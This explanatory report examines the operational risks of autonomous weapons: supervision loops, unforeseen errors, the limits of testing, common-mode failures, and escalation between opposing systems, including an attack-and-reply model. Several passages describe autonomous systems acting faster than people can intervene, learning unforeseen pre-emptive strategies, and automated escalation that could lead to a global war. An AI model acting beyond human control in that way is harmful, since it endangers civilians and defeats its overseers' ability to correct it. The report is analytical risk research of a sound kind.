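# Operational risks of autonomous weapons: unpredictable behaviour, clashes between opposing systems, and too little time for people to intervene

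## What autonomous weapons are and how people supervise them

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has launched it or switched it on. Its sensors and software determine what it strikes. Some autonomous weapons are old and simple, such as landmines. Others combine a radar with a computer, such as the guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, and some newer drones pick out vehicles in a camera image. Governments have discussed in Geneva for more than a decade whether to restrict autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 they gave their experts another two years, A News reported.

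Much of that debate concerns law and ethics, above all whether a machine should ever determine who dies. More practical risks would remain even if everyone agreed on the answer. An autonomous weapon may err in a situation nobody foresaw, or it and an opposing system may react to each other in ways neither side intended. Either can happen before a person is able to intervene.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

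The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the U.S. Department of Defense have very different purposes but define autonomous weapons in nearly the same words. The ICRC, which promotes the laws of war and wants a new treaty on these weapons, describes them in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as systems that, after activation, "can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American armed forces, describes them as systems that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to apply force to it. The American wording goes back to 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the revised directive drops the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator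 as a person.

Both definitions depend on what the weapon does, not on how it looks or how sophisticated it is. The ICRC explicitly says that such a weapon need not use artificial intelligence. It counts mines as crude autonomous weapons, but the directive leaves them out of its scope.

An autonomous weapon selects individual targets using a target profile, the sensor pattern that people set it to attack. The sensors may measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio emissions. The profile may be the infrared signature of a type of armoured vehicle, its outline, or the speed and direction at which it travels. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* describes a profile as "a generalized approximation of a type of target". When something in the surroundings matches the profile, the weapon strikes. The user has therefore chosen a category of target, and usually an area and a period,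 but "does not choose, or even know" the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack, as the ICRC put it in its position of May 2021. The weapon cannot take into account anything the profile leaves out, so if the profile consists of a radar signal, the weapon cannot take into account who is standing beside the radar.

This excludes two kinds of weapon that news reports often confuse with autonomous ones. The first is the remotely piloted drone, which an operator steers from a distance. The operator selects the target and decides when to fire. The second is a drone or missile that keeps tracking a target a person has already chosen. For example, an operator marks a vehicle on a screen, and the drone follows and hits it even though the radio link has dropped. The ICRC does not regard "locking on" to a pre-defined target as enough to make a weapon autonomous, and the U.S. Department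 of Defense directive calls such a weapon semi-autonomous. Under the directive, the software of a semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, rank them, time the shot and guide the munition, provided that a person decides which targets to attack.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compares two weapons that home in on radar emissions, the American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy. Scharre classes the HARM as semi-autonomous because it flies at a radar that a person has selected. The Harpy, which has existed since the early 1990s, is autonomous because it circles over a wide area and attacks radars that it finds there.

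The line is less clear when a person approves a group of targets. The directive allows this for a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, but not for a type of tank in general. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives a hypothetical case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not settle whether a person has selected the targets if the swarm then searches the area for individual tanks. The case matters for safety as well as law, because the drones would be searching on their own in a place that no longer looks as it did when someone approved the attack.

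### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The common vocabulary for supervision pictures a loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and asks where the person stands.

With a human in the loop, the machine performs a step and then waits for approval. A computer that downloads an update but installs it only when its owner clicks "yes" works this way, and so does a semi-autonomous weapon. Just Security, relying on a 2023 interview with the chief executive of the American company Anduril, reports that users of the company's Altius drone operate it this way, with the drone finding a possible target and the operator then deciding whether to attack or abort.

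With a human on the loop, the machine keeps operating unless a person stops it, just as cruise control holds a car's speed until the driver brakes. Supervised autonomous weapons work this way. One example is the close-in weapon system, a rapid-firing gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. It can detect and shoot at targets by itself while a crew member watches and can cancel or suspend the attack.

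When a human is out of the loop, no one can watch the machine and stop it in time. Scharre's everyday example is a thermostat in an empty house, whose owners find out whether it worked properly when they come home. The Harpy is again the military example. Weapons in both supervised and fully autonomous operation count as autonomous weapons, because they attack without waiting for approval.

Not everyone uses the labels this way. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on military artificial intelligence, applies "semi-autonomous" to systems with a human on the loop. It also classes the Phalanx, the U.S. Navy's close-in gun, and Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence as out of the loop, because a person's ability to monitor and react is so far behind the machine's. The disagreement is partly about words, but the point about reaction speed is sound, since an off switch does not provide supervision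 if nobody can reach it in time. The U.S. Department of Defense directive likewise defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators must be able to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car, whose brake and steering wheel are a real safeguard at low speed with an attentive driver, but give "merely the illusion of control" in dense traffic at motorway speed when the driver is looking elsewhere.

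A weapon's category depends as much on orders as on engineering. Anduril markets the Altius as a drone with an operator *on* the loop, and it can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but its users have chosen to keep a person *in* the loop. A change of policy could move it to another category with little or no change to the aircraft.

Most militaries currently use autonomous weapons cautiously. The ICRC reports that human operators supervise almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, that many of the weapons are fixed in place, and that their usual targets are missiles, radars and warships in areas without civilians. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening as armed forces adopt swarms and loitering munitions (drones that wait in the air for a target) and consider a wider range of targets.

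### Unintended engagements and the two parts of control

The most important failure is an unintended engagement, an attack on people or objects that the human operators did not intend to attack. The U.S. Department of Defense directive also counts unacceptable damage around a legitimate target as an unintended engagement. It lists things that can go wrong, including coding errors, faulty displays, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". An unintended engagement can happen without any malfunction. For example, a weapon built to attack every radar with a certain signature is working as designed when it attacks a neutral country's radar with the same signature.

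Scharre warns that an autonomous weapon may hit its own side (fratricide), kill or injure civilians, or cause inadvertent escalation, in which actions widen a conflict without being meant to. In a tense stand-off, one mistaken strike on a warship can look to the other side like the start of a war, and an explanation that the software misread a signal may come too late or not be believed.

Scharre acknowledges that people do all of these things too, and that an autonomous weapon may perform better than a person under normal conditions. But when a weapon pauses for a person before each attack, he argues, the operator may fail to prevent one bad strike but can usually stop the next, whereas a weapon that doesn't pause may keep striking. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing them to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, since a weapon that never fired would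 be safe but useless.

According to Scharre, controlling a weapon that nobody steers in real time requires two things. The operator must be able to predict how it will behave in the environment where it is going, including the conditions under which it will fail, so as to use it only where it will behave properly. The operator must also be able to correct it when it fails anyway. Scharre measures risk by the probability and consequences of a loss of control. Good prediction lowers the probability, while quick correction reduces the consequences by limiting the weapon's damage potential, which is the harm it can do before someone corrects it or it stops by itself.

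Prediction and intervention can partly make up for each other. Nobody can intervene once someone has stepped on a mine, so its users have to rely on prediction, for instance by fencing off the field. A crew that watches a slow system closely can tolerate more surprises from it. Problems arise when both prediction and intervention are weak, and each of the risks in this report weakens at least one of them.

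Unforeseen situations make an autonomous system's behaviour harder to predict. Scharre argues that a complex autonomous system may behave predictably and safely under most conditions, contrary to the common belief that such systems are simply unpredictable. Because nobody can check its behaviour under all conditions, its operators do not know exactly where the safe ones end. More capable software handles more situations but makes that boundary harder to see, even for trained users.

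The faster an autonomous weapon attacks, the harder it is for a person to correct its mistakes. The operator needs time to notice that something is wrong, understand it and act, and the order may take more time to reach the weapon. If the weapon completes several attacks in that time, an operator with the authority to stop it will still be too late to protect the people those attacks hit.

A hostile system makes it harder for operators to predict what their weapon will do and to correct it. The operator does not know how the enemy's software works, and the enemy has good reason to keep it secret, so the operator can only guess what will happen when the two systems meet. The enemy will also try to mislead the weapon with false signals or take it over. The ICRC lists unforeseen interactions with enemy weapons among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.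 Each side can switch off only its own weapons, and only if jamming has not cut its link to them. The side that switches off first may be left undefended.

### Why militaries want them, and why the evidence is scattered

Militaries still have strong reasons to want autonomous weapons. An enemy can defeat a remotely piloted drone by jamming its radio link. A drone that can finish the attack alone does not have this weakness, which is a large part of autonomy's appeal in Ukraine. In a saturation attack, the attacker sends more missiles or drones at once than the defenders can handle individually, and having a person approve every shot slows the defence. Even a single fast missile may leave a crew only moments to react. The U.S. Department of Defense directive reflects this reasoning by waiving its special senior review for supervised weapons that protect crewed bases and vessels from "time-critical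 or saturation attacks". American planners have since gone further. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes a revised targeting doctrine according to which the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied in the same report that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes an order of 30 September 2026 to prepare an autonomous warfare command by October 2027. Autonomy is most useful when links fail, targets are many and time is short, but a person is least able to correct the weapon in those same conditions.

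Evidence on how often these weapons fail, and how badly, is scarce. People supervise nearly all the systems now in service, so there is no long record of fully autonomous operation to study, and after a strike outsiders can seldom tell who or what selected the target. A 2021 United Nations report described how forces in Libya used the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against convoys and retreating fighters, apparently without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes this, and the question remains unresolved. A News notes that public information does not always establish how far a person was involved in a given attack. The evidence is also harder to interpret because contractors, as Just Security observes, describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Researchers therefore combine several kinds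 of evidence. They draw theory from accidents in other complex technologies, and data from financial markets, where rival trading algorithms already react to each other at speed. They use simulations and wargames to study crises that have not happened, and experiments to test how well people supervise machines. Investigations of air-defence accidents and reports from the battlefield provide the most direct evidence about the weapons, but the accidents are few and the reports often come from parties to the war. Financial markets involve no weapons and wargame players face no real danger, so a finding from any one of these sources is stronger when another kind of evidence supports it.

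## Why errors arise in unforeseen situations and how far they can spread

People give a machine autonomy so that it can handle situations they cannot list in advance. Scharre uses the example of a self-driving car in a crowded city. Nobody can write down before the trip when the car should stop, turn or give way, so its software has to decide along the route. As a result, nobody can list the car's actions in advance. The same is true of a drone that searches a coastline for radars.

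### A boundary that is hard to find

Scharre argues that such machines are often predictable, but only up to a boundary that their operators cannot locate exactly. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes technical from operational predictability. The first is whether a system keeps performing its task as well as it did in testing or earlier use, and the second is whether people can anticipate its individual actions on a given mission. A drone that correctly identifies armoured vehicles 99 times in 100, in trial after trial, is technically predictable, but its operators may still not know which vehicle it will attack next.

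Any autonomous system has some operational unpredictability, even when it works perfectly, and a commander can accept this if every action the weapon might take is acceptable. The danger comes when the system stops being technically predictable and nobody notices. An autonomous system does what its program specifies, which makes it reliable in ordinary conditions but is also why an alarm clock set to p.m. instead of a.m. lets its owner oversleep. Scharre calls this quality brittleness. A program carries out even a foolish instruction that a person might realise makes no sense in the circumstances.

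Operators who know a system's limits can work within them. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes two cases. If testing shows that a targeting camera may mistake trees for civilians, soldiers will watch for that error. If an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for a group of people, and testing never revealed this, soldiers have no reason to doubt the machine until the shooting is over. The article draws on a later report by Holland Michel, who said in UNIDIR's announcement of it that the failure modes of autonomous systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" is too strong, since testing does reveal some of them, but no one can tell from the errors already found how many remain.

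### Where the errors come from

UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) distinguishes failures from accidents. A failure is any loss of intended function, and an accident is a failure that harms unintended people, or harms people at an unintended time or place. A weapon that fails may keep working in an altered way, which is worse than stopping if the weapon is armed.

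The simplest cause is a mistake in the code. Scharre cites industry estimates of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of software, though rigorous testing has in some cases cut the rate to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so even these lower rates would leave between 2,000 and 10,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless. NASA reduced the known errors in the space shuttle's software to zero, but that software had only about 500,000 lines, and the work took whole teams of engineers.

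A system may also fail because two components, each working as designed, interact in a way no one considered. The number of possible combinations grows too fast for anyone to check them all. A computer testing a million combinations per second would take 13 days to get through the trillion or so combinations of forty on-off settings, but more than 36,000 years for sixty settings. The U.S. Air Force's chief scientist concluded in 2015 that autonomous software has too many possible states for exhaustive testing.

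A system's surroundings can also combine with its software in ways that cause errors. According to Scharre, eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line, and the Air Force nearly lost them. The story rests on a retired general's remarks on CNN in 2007, so its details are uncertain. The engineers all knew that the date line existed, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. A weapon's surroundings may also change between launch and attack. UNIDIR's examples of possible causes of failure include civilian objects that resemble targets and a change, after launch, in the circumstances that justified using force. During a long or distant mission, the assumptions on which planners approved it may cease to hold. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021),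 a study for the U.S. Navy that turned hundreds of documents into a checklist of 565 risk questions, treats a mission's duration and geographic extent as a risk in its own right.

Opacity, which affects even conventional automation, makes all these errors harder to foresee and diagnose. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots recognised within 11 seconds that they had lost their speed readings, and the aircraft was still flying normally. They then repeatedly misread its behaviour, stalled it and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Scharre attributes part of their confusion to poor displays and to automated processes they could not follow.

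Systems that learn from data are even more opaque. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes two forms of opacity. A system is opaque in practice when people could understand it given enough time and skill, but it has too many connections for anyone to trace. It is opaque in principle when no one, including its developers, can understand it, for instance because training produced internal patterns whose meaning nobody can identify. Wood and Rebera argue that nearly every system trained on large datasets is opaque in both ways.

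Such a system can also make mistakes that no person would. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) labelled images as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence, though to people the images looked like static or wavy lines. The researchers had generated the images to fool the networks, so the experiment does not measure how often such errors occur in the field. But it shows why an operator cannot predict a network's mistakes by asking what might confuse a person.

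Wood and Rebera compare two uses of the same opaque recognition software. In the first, the software flags an unarmed person as a threat, but a guard looks at the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. In the second, the software makes the same error as part of an autonomous weapon, and the weapon attacks. Users cannot prevent this by restricting where they send the weapon, because they do not know what would trigger the error.

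### When the world no longer matches the data

A learned system performs best in conditions like those in its training data. War constantly produces conditions that differ from them, a problem called distribution shift. In the advocacy paper *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) give the example of software that no longer classifies an army's soldiers correctly after the army changes the uniforms the software was trained on. They add that the longer a war lasts, the more battlefield conditions differ from the training data.

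Armed forces rarely publish their systems' failures, so Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, examines self-driving cars, which have a public accident record. American regulators require companies to report crashes that happen while a car is driving itself. Cummings sorted the 2023 crashes in California by cause. In half of them, the car braked hard, possibly for an obstacle that did not exist, and another vehicle hit it from behind. In another 33%, the car responded badly to someone else's unexpected action. Missed obstacles accounted for 10% and faulty planning for 7%.

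Cummings reports that developers had anticipated only the missed obstacles and the planning errors, which together account for 17% of the crashes. The other causes emerged after the cars went onto public roads. These figures are shares of crashes, so they do not measure how often the cars crash, and deciding what caused a sudden stop takes some judgement. Still, the figures show that capable companies with a strong commercial interest in safety failed to foresee the most common ways their cars would crash.

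A crash in San Francisco in late 2023 shows how one unforeseen event can lead to another. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car detected her and braked but struck her, and she ended up underneath it, where it had no sensors. Its accelerometers registered a collision, but the software did not combine that signal with the earlier camera image to infer where she was. The car then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Cummings doubts that a human driver would have moved the car.

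### What testing can and cannot establish

Testing is the obvious remedy, and simple probability can show how much is needed to detect a rare error. Suppose a weapon has an unknown probability *p* of attacking wrongly in any one encounter, and it completes *n* independent trials without an error. The probability of that record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate compatible with the record at the usual 95% confidence level. The result is very close to 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three.

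A hundred trials without an error rule out only error rates above about 3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 trials without an error. At one live trial every ten minutes, day and night, that takes nearly six years. If one error occurs, the number needed rises to about 474,000.

The calculation is also valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use, and both conditions are hard to meet. Running one simulated scenario 300,000 times is closer to a single test than to 300,000. A test range has no real enemy on it, and a simulation contains only the situations its programmers thought to include. Cummings argues that countries should build physical test ranges for military AI, because simulation alone may never reveal the hidden faults. After a software update, trials of the old version are weaker evidence of how the new one will behave. Wood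 and Rebera point out that developers may retrain a learned system within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version.

Besides counting trials, engineers can prove that a small piece of code meets its specification, test components separately and limit the weapon to conditions they understand well. These methods can justify more confidence than the rule of three does, especially for a simple weapon in an uncluttered place such as the open sea. They help least with complex learned software in a crowded environment, where no one can write a complete specification to check the software against.

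Even a weapon with a very low error rate is likely to make a wrong attack if it has enough encounters. If it attacks wrongly in one encounter in a million, the chance of at least one wrong attack is about 1% over 10,000 encounters and 95% over 3 million. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and a Pentagon advisory board estimated that there had been millions of possible encounters between the batteries and friendly aircraft. Weapons could therefore make no errors in testing and still make one in wartime, without anyone having been careless or especially unlucky.

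### How much harm one error can do

Since some errors will get through, the harm each can do matters as much as its probability. According to Scharre, a weapon's damage potential depends on the inherent hazard of a single attack, how fast the weapon attacks, how long people take to intervene, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel in search of targets. The hazard of a single attack depends on the warhead and the type of target. A 2,000-pound bomb is more hazardous than a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets only tanks.

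For a single weapon, the number of wrong attacks is the intervention time divided by the interval between attacks, up to the limit of its ammunition. If a weapon with eight rounds attacks once every 5 seconds and its operator needs 30 seconds to notice the failure and stop it, it will make six wrong attacks. If the operator needs a minute, it will make eight and run out of ammunition. Cutting the intervention time from 30 seconds to 15 would prevent three of the six wrong attacks, and so would loading only three rounds.

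Errors do more harm when weapons are identical, because a software flaw that causes one weapon to misidentify a target is present in every other weapon with the same software. When one cause disables or misdirects many systems at once, engineers call it a common-mode failure. If 50 of the weapons in the example operate together, the six wrong attacks become 300, or 400 with one-minute interventions. These are worst cases, because they assume that all 50 weapons meet the triggering conditions at the same time and find enough wrong targets within reach. But a faulty update or a change in the enemy's radar signals, for example, could affect a whole force in one day.

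The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 shows how a common cause can defeat safeguards that look independent. The plant could cope with an earthquake or a loss of mains power, and had flood walls about 30 feet high. An offshore earthquake cut off the mains supply and also sent waves of more than 40 feet over the walls. The flood knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators, which stood in low-lying areas. The extra generators protected the plant if one broke down, but not if a flood reached nearly all of them at once.

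### The same fault in four weapons

Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars to isolate the effect of autonomy. Two exist, the HARM missile and the Harpy loitering munition, and the other two are hypothetical reusable drones that carry several missiles. One drone needs a person's approval for each target, and the other attacks without approval. Scharre supposes that all four use the same sensor and software, with a fault that makes them misidentify friendly or civilian objects as enemy radars.

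| Weapon | Opportunity to find a wrong target | Wrong attacks by one faulty weapon |
|---|---|---|
| HARM | About four and a half minutes of flight towards a radar that a person selected | At most one |
| Harpy | More than two and a half hours over a wide area | At most one |
| Drone with human approval | A long search, but each missile flies only at an approved target | Often one before the operator stops approving |
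| Drone without human approval | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours, over possibly thousands of miles | Up to the number of missiles on board |

The HARM and the Harpy can each destroy only one wrong target, but the Harpy is much more likely to find one because it stays in the air more than 30 times as long and searches for targets as it flies. An operator who learns of the fault can stop launching either weapon but may be unable to recall Harpies already in flight, so the damage grows with the number launched in the previous two and a half hours.

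Both drones cover the same ground, but one causes less harm because it pauses for an operator's approval. A long search is therefore not dangerous in itself. This comparison assumes that the operator receives enough information to judge the target and uses it. If the operator approves everything the software proposes, the pause does little more than delay the attack.

Approval also lets people use knowledge that the weapon lacks. Someone launching a HARM can consider whether the target radar is in a residential district, which someone launching a Harpy cannot do. Scharre notes that reusable drones add a further hazard because commanders may send them on patrol before fighting has begun. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, but an armed autonomous drone on patrol could turn a routine flight into an attack that no commander had decided on.

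### Whether accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce serious accidents however well people run them. These technologies are complex, meaning that their parts can interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. They are also tightly coupled, so a failure in one part passes to the next before anyone can contain it. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent.

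His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. As Scharre retells it, moisture from a leaking seal in the cooling system got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling-water pumps. The turbines shut down automatically and emergency pumps started. But someone had left a valve closed in the emergency line, and a repair tag on the control panel covered the light that would have shown this. The reactor overheated and shut down. Its core still gave off heat, so the pressure rose and a relief valve opened to release steam. The valve then stuck open, but the operators didn't know because its indicator light did not alert them.

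That sequence began within seconds, in a control room with some 2,000 alarms. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one, and some of their corrective actions in the meantime were wrong. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion. Each fault was small and fixable, but nobody had foreseen that these particular faults would occur together and hide one another.

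UNIDIR expects autonomous weapons to be both complex and tightly coupled, or to form part of larger military systems that are. It warns of feedback loops that operators cannot observe directly and may not know exist. An autonomous weapon also removes one of the main sources of slack, the pause while a person considers the next attack. Perrow's theory implies that more safety devices may not compensate for this, because each device adds parts that can interact. At Three Mile Island, for example, the leak caused damage by triggering an automatic shut-off.

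The theory has serious critics. In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology with remarkably few accidents. Examples include air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets a few metres from fuel and bombs. The researchers attributed the low accident rate to constant training, overlapping checks, open reporting of mistakes and letting the person closest to a problem act on it, whatever their rank, so that even a junior sailor who sees something wrong can halt a landing.

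The sociologist Andrew Hopkins disputes that Perrow's best-known case, Three Mile Island, fits his theory, arguing that better management could have prevented the accident. In 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there had misread the signs in much the same way, but the warning did not reach the crew at Three Mile Island. Fukushima is disputed on similar grounds. Scharre presents it as a failure of foresight by careful organisations, but the Japanese parliament's investigation commission called it a man-made disaster and blamed the operator and its regulators for neglecting known risks.

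The dispute is hard to settle because normal accident theory does not predict how often accidents will occur, so a disaster appears to confirm it but a long safe period does not refute it. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) using the history of American nuclear weapons, a case that should have favoured the high-reliability view. He found a series of dangerous near-accidents, some caused by safety measures, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. However, none of the incidents led to an accidental nuclear detonation or war, so supporters of the high-reliability view can also cite the record.

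Both theories can be partly right about autonomous weapons, because they apply to different stages of use. Before launch, good organisation can reduce errors through maintenance, honest testing and careful choice of missions. After launch, many of the safeguards on a carrier's flight deck are missing. For example, no sailor is standing by to stop a drone 100 miles away. High-reliability organisations also learn by doing the same thing many times and discussing what went wrong, whereas armed forces may use a new weapon rarely and in secret. Cummings credits shared accident reports with solving the problems that automation brought to commercial aviation in the 1990s. Self-driving car companies have been unwilling to share theirs, and militaries are no more open.

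### Whether machines would err less often than people

The most important argument for accepting these risks is that people make terrible mistakes in war too. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has long argued that autonomous weapons could eventually cause fewer civilian casualties than human soldiers do. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of a target, even if it is destroyed while waiting. It feels no fear or anger and takes no revenge. It may also be able to combine information from many sensors faster than a soldier under fire. Arkin argues that research could produce machines that do better than people in narrow, well-defined situations, and that a ban would prevent this, though he does not claim that present systems achieve it in general.

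Self-driving cars offer a partial test of such claims, since their supporters also say that they outperform people. Cummings rejects the comparison because every company still relies on remote staff to help the cars out of difficult situations, so the safety record reflects the performance of people and machines together. A good record achieved with human help is therefore weak evidence for a weapon that would have none, and Cummings notes that weapons move too fast for people to oversee them in that way. The objection does not show that the cars are dangerous.

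Scharre grants that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than a person, but argues that thousands of copies of one program can make the same mistake in the same way at the same time. Thousands of soldiers will almost never do this, because different people tend to reach different conclusions in the same situation.

Suppose 1,000 soldiers face a confusing situation each day, and each has an independent 1% chance of attacking the wrong target. On average, ten do so daily. Suppose 1,000 identical machines would handle the same situation correctly on 999 days out of 1,000, but all attack the wrong target on the remaining day. They would average one wrong attack a day, a tenth of the human figure, which supports Arkin's side of the argument. But all 1,000 of their wrong attacks would happen on the same day. An army can investigate ten mistakes and carry on, whereas 1,000 attacks on its own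 troops or on a neutral country could make it lose the battle or give it a new enemy.

Real soldiers are less independent than those in this example because they share training, rumours and faulty maps, and one wrong order can send a whole unit against the wrong village. Real machines are also less uniform, since they operate in different places and may not all meet the conditions that trigger an error. The difference between people and machines is therefore one of degree, but it still affects what evidence a military needs, because an average error rate, however low, does not show how many errors would occur at once.

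## How opposing autonomous systems could set each other off

Some unintended engagements happen only when opposing autonomous weapons meet. Suppose that two hostile states, A and B, patrol the same strait with armed autonomous drones. A's drones fly towards any unknown aircraft to identify it. B's drones switch on a targeting radar when an aircraft approaches fast, as a warning to turn away. A's drones treat a targeting radar as the start of an attack, and fire. Each rule is reasonable and could pass testing, because a pilot on a test range would turn away when warned. But when the drones meet, a routine identification leads to a missile launch within seconds, although nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has ordered an attack.

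*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes in general terms how this kind of escalation could emerge from automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond, even if no AI system decides to start a conflict. The extreme case is a "flash war", a rapid escalation between automated systems, named after the flash crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms helped drive down American share prices within minutes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons could fall into similar feedback loops and escalate violence before people can intervene. No one has observed a flash war, so the arguments for and against the idea are mostly theoretical.

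### Why each side's tests are not enough

In the strait, each drone's actions change what the other's sensors detect, and therefore what the other does next. Once the two fleets meet, they form a tightly coupled system that no one has designed or tested. A can test its own drones thoroughly, but it can't test how they will interact with B's, because B keeps its software secret and any simulated enemy will rest partly on guesses.

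Leys (2018) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* that a state therefore cannot be certain when its own weapons might fire the first shot, whether because of a glitch or because the software has adopted a strategy of pre-emptive strikes that its commanders did not foresee. Leys points to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's top player of the board game Go in 2017. In games against itself, AlphaGo developed strategies that experts described as "from an alternate dimension". The comparison applies best to weapons that learn or plan. A ship's gun with fixed rules will not invent a strategy, but the fixed rules of different systems can still interact in harmful ways, as the drones in the strait illustrate.

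Leys also doubts that experience will reduce the uncertainty. Both sides keep replacing their systems, so what they learn when two older systems meet may not apply to newer ones.

### Deception

An enemy will study a weapon and try to confuse its sensors, for example by sending false signals. A cheap drone that looks like a bomber on radar can draw fire until the defender runs out of missiles, and imitating a friendly aircraft's signal can make a weapon hold its fire.

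Another method exploits a reaction that is working correctly, with sensors and software performing exactly as they did in testing. Some defences can already target the source of incoming fire automatically (Altmann and Sauer, 2017, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*). An enemy who knows this could fire from beside a hospital or a neutral ship to draw the defender's automatic fire onto it.

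Leys concludes that a perfectly predictable weapon would be vulnerable to a more adaptable one. But operators need to predict what their weapon will do to use it safely. Secrecy partly resolves this conflict by making the weapon harder for opponents to predict, but an opponent who doesn't know what triggers the weapon may trigger it by mistake. According to an essay on escalation in The Forge, a website of Australia's Department of Defence, rivals often keep a conflict limited by respecting thresholds that both recognise, even without a formal agreement. A trigger hidden in secret software cannot be such a threshold.

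A third party could also trick two rivals' systems into a clash. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, lists "catalytic" escalation, in which a third party draws two others into a conflict, among the ways a crisis could get out of control unintentionally. If the two sides' weapons respond automatically, the third party might only have to imitate the right radar signal, and it would not have to fool any person until after the first shots.

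### A simple model of attack and reply

A small model shows what determines whether a false alarm dies out or grows. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that each attack provokes on average *R* replies, and that one round of replies takes *t* seconds. A false alarm causes one attack, which provokes *R* replies, which provoke *R*² more, and so on. After *n* rounds, the total number of attacks is

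1 + *R* + *R*² + … + *R*ⁿ = (*R*ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / (*R* − 1), if *R* is not exactly 1.

If *R* is below 1, the exchange dies out by itself and the total number of attacks approaches 1/(1 − *R*). If *R* is 0.8, an attack triggered by a false alarm leads to 5 attacks in total, including the first.

If *R* is above 1, the exchange keeps growing until something stops it, and speed becomes critical. If *R* is 1.5 and people step in after 20 seconds, rounds lasting 2 seconds allow ten rounds and about 171 attacks before then. Rounds lasting 10 seconds allow only two rounds and about 5 attacks.

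Intervention time matters much more here than for a single faulty weapon, where doubling it at most doubles the number of wrong attacks. In this model, with 2-second rounds, about 21 attacks happen before an intervention at 10 seconds, 171 before one at 20 seconds, and almost 10,000 before one at 40 seconds.

The model leaves out limits on ammunition and range, as well as orders to hold fire, so no real exchange would reach 10,000 attacks this way. If each side has 40 missiles within reach of the other, the total cannot exceed 80. Destroyed weapons also cannot return fire. All of these factors lower *R* as the fighting goes on. But *R* could rise at first, for instance if the opening shots put neighbouring units on alert and their weapons join in.

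*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which *R* might come to exceed 1. Political leaders show toughness during negotiations by programming stricter red lines into their drone fleets. The automated counterattacks are excessive, so each one crosses another of the opponent's red lines. Leaders who want to reverse the process find it technically difficult and fear looking weak. The scenario ends in a global war that kills almost everyone. That outcome requires many further steps, and the paper presents it as a possibility to avoid, not a prediction.

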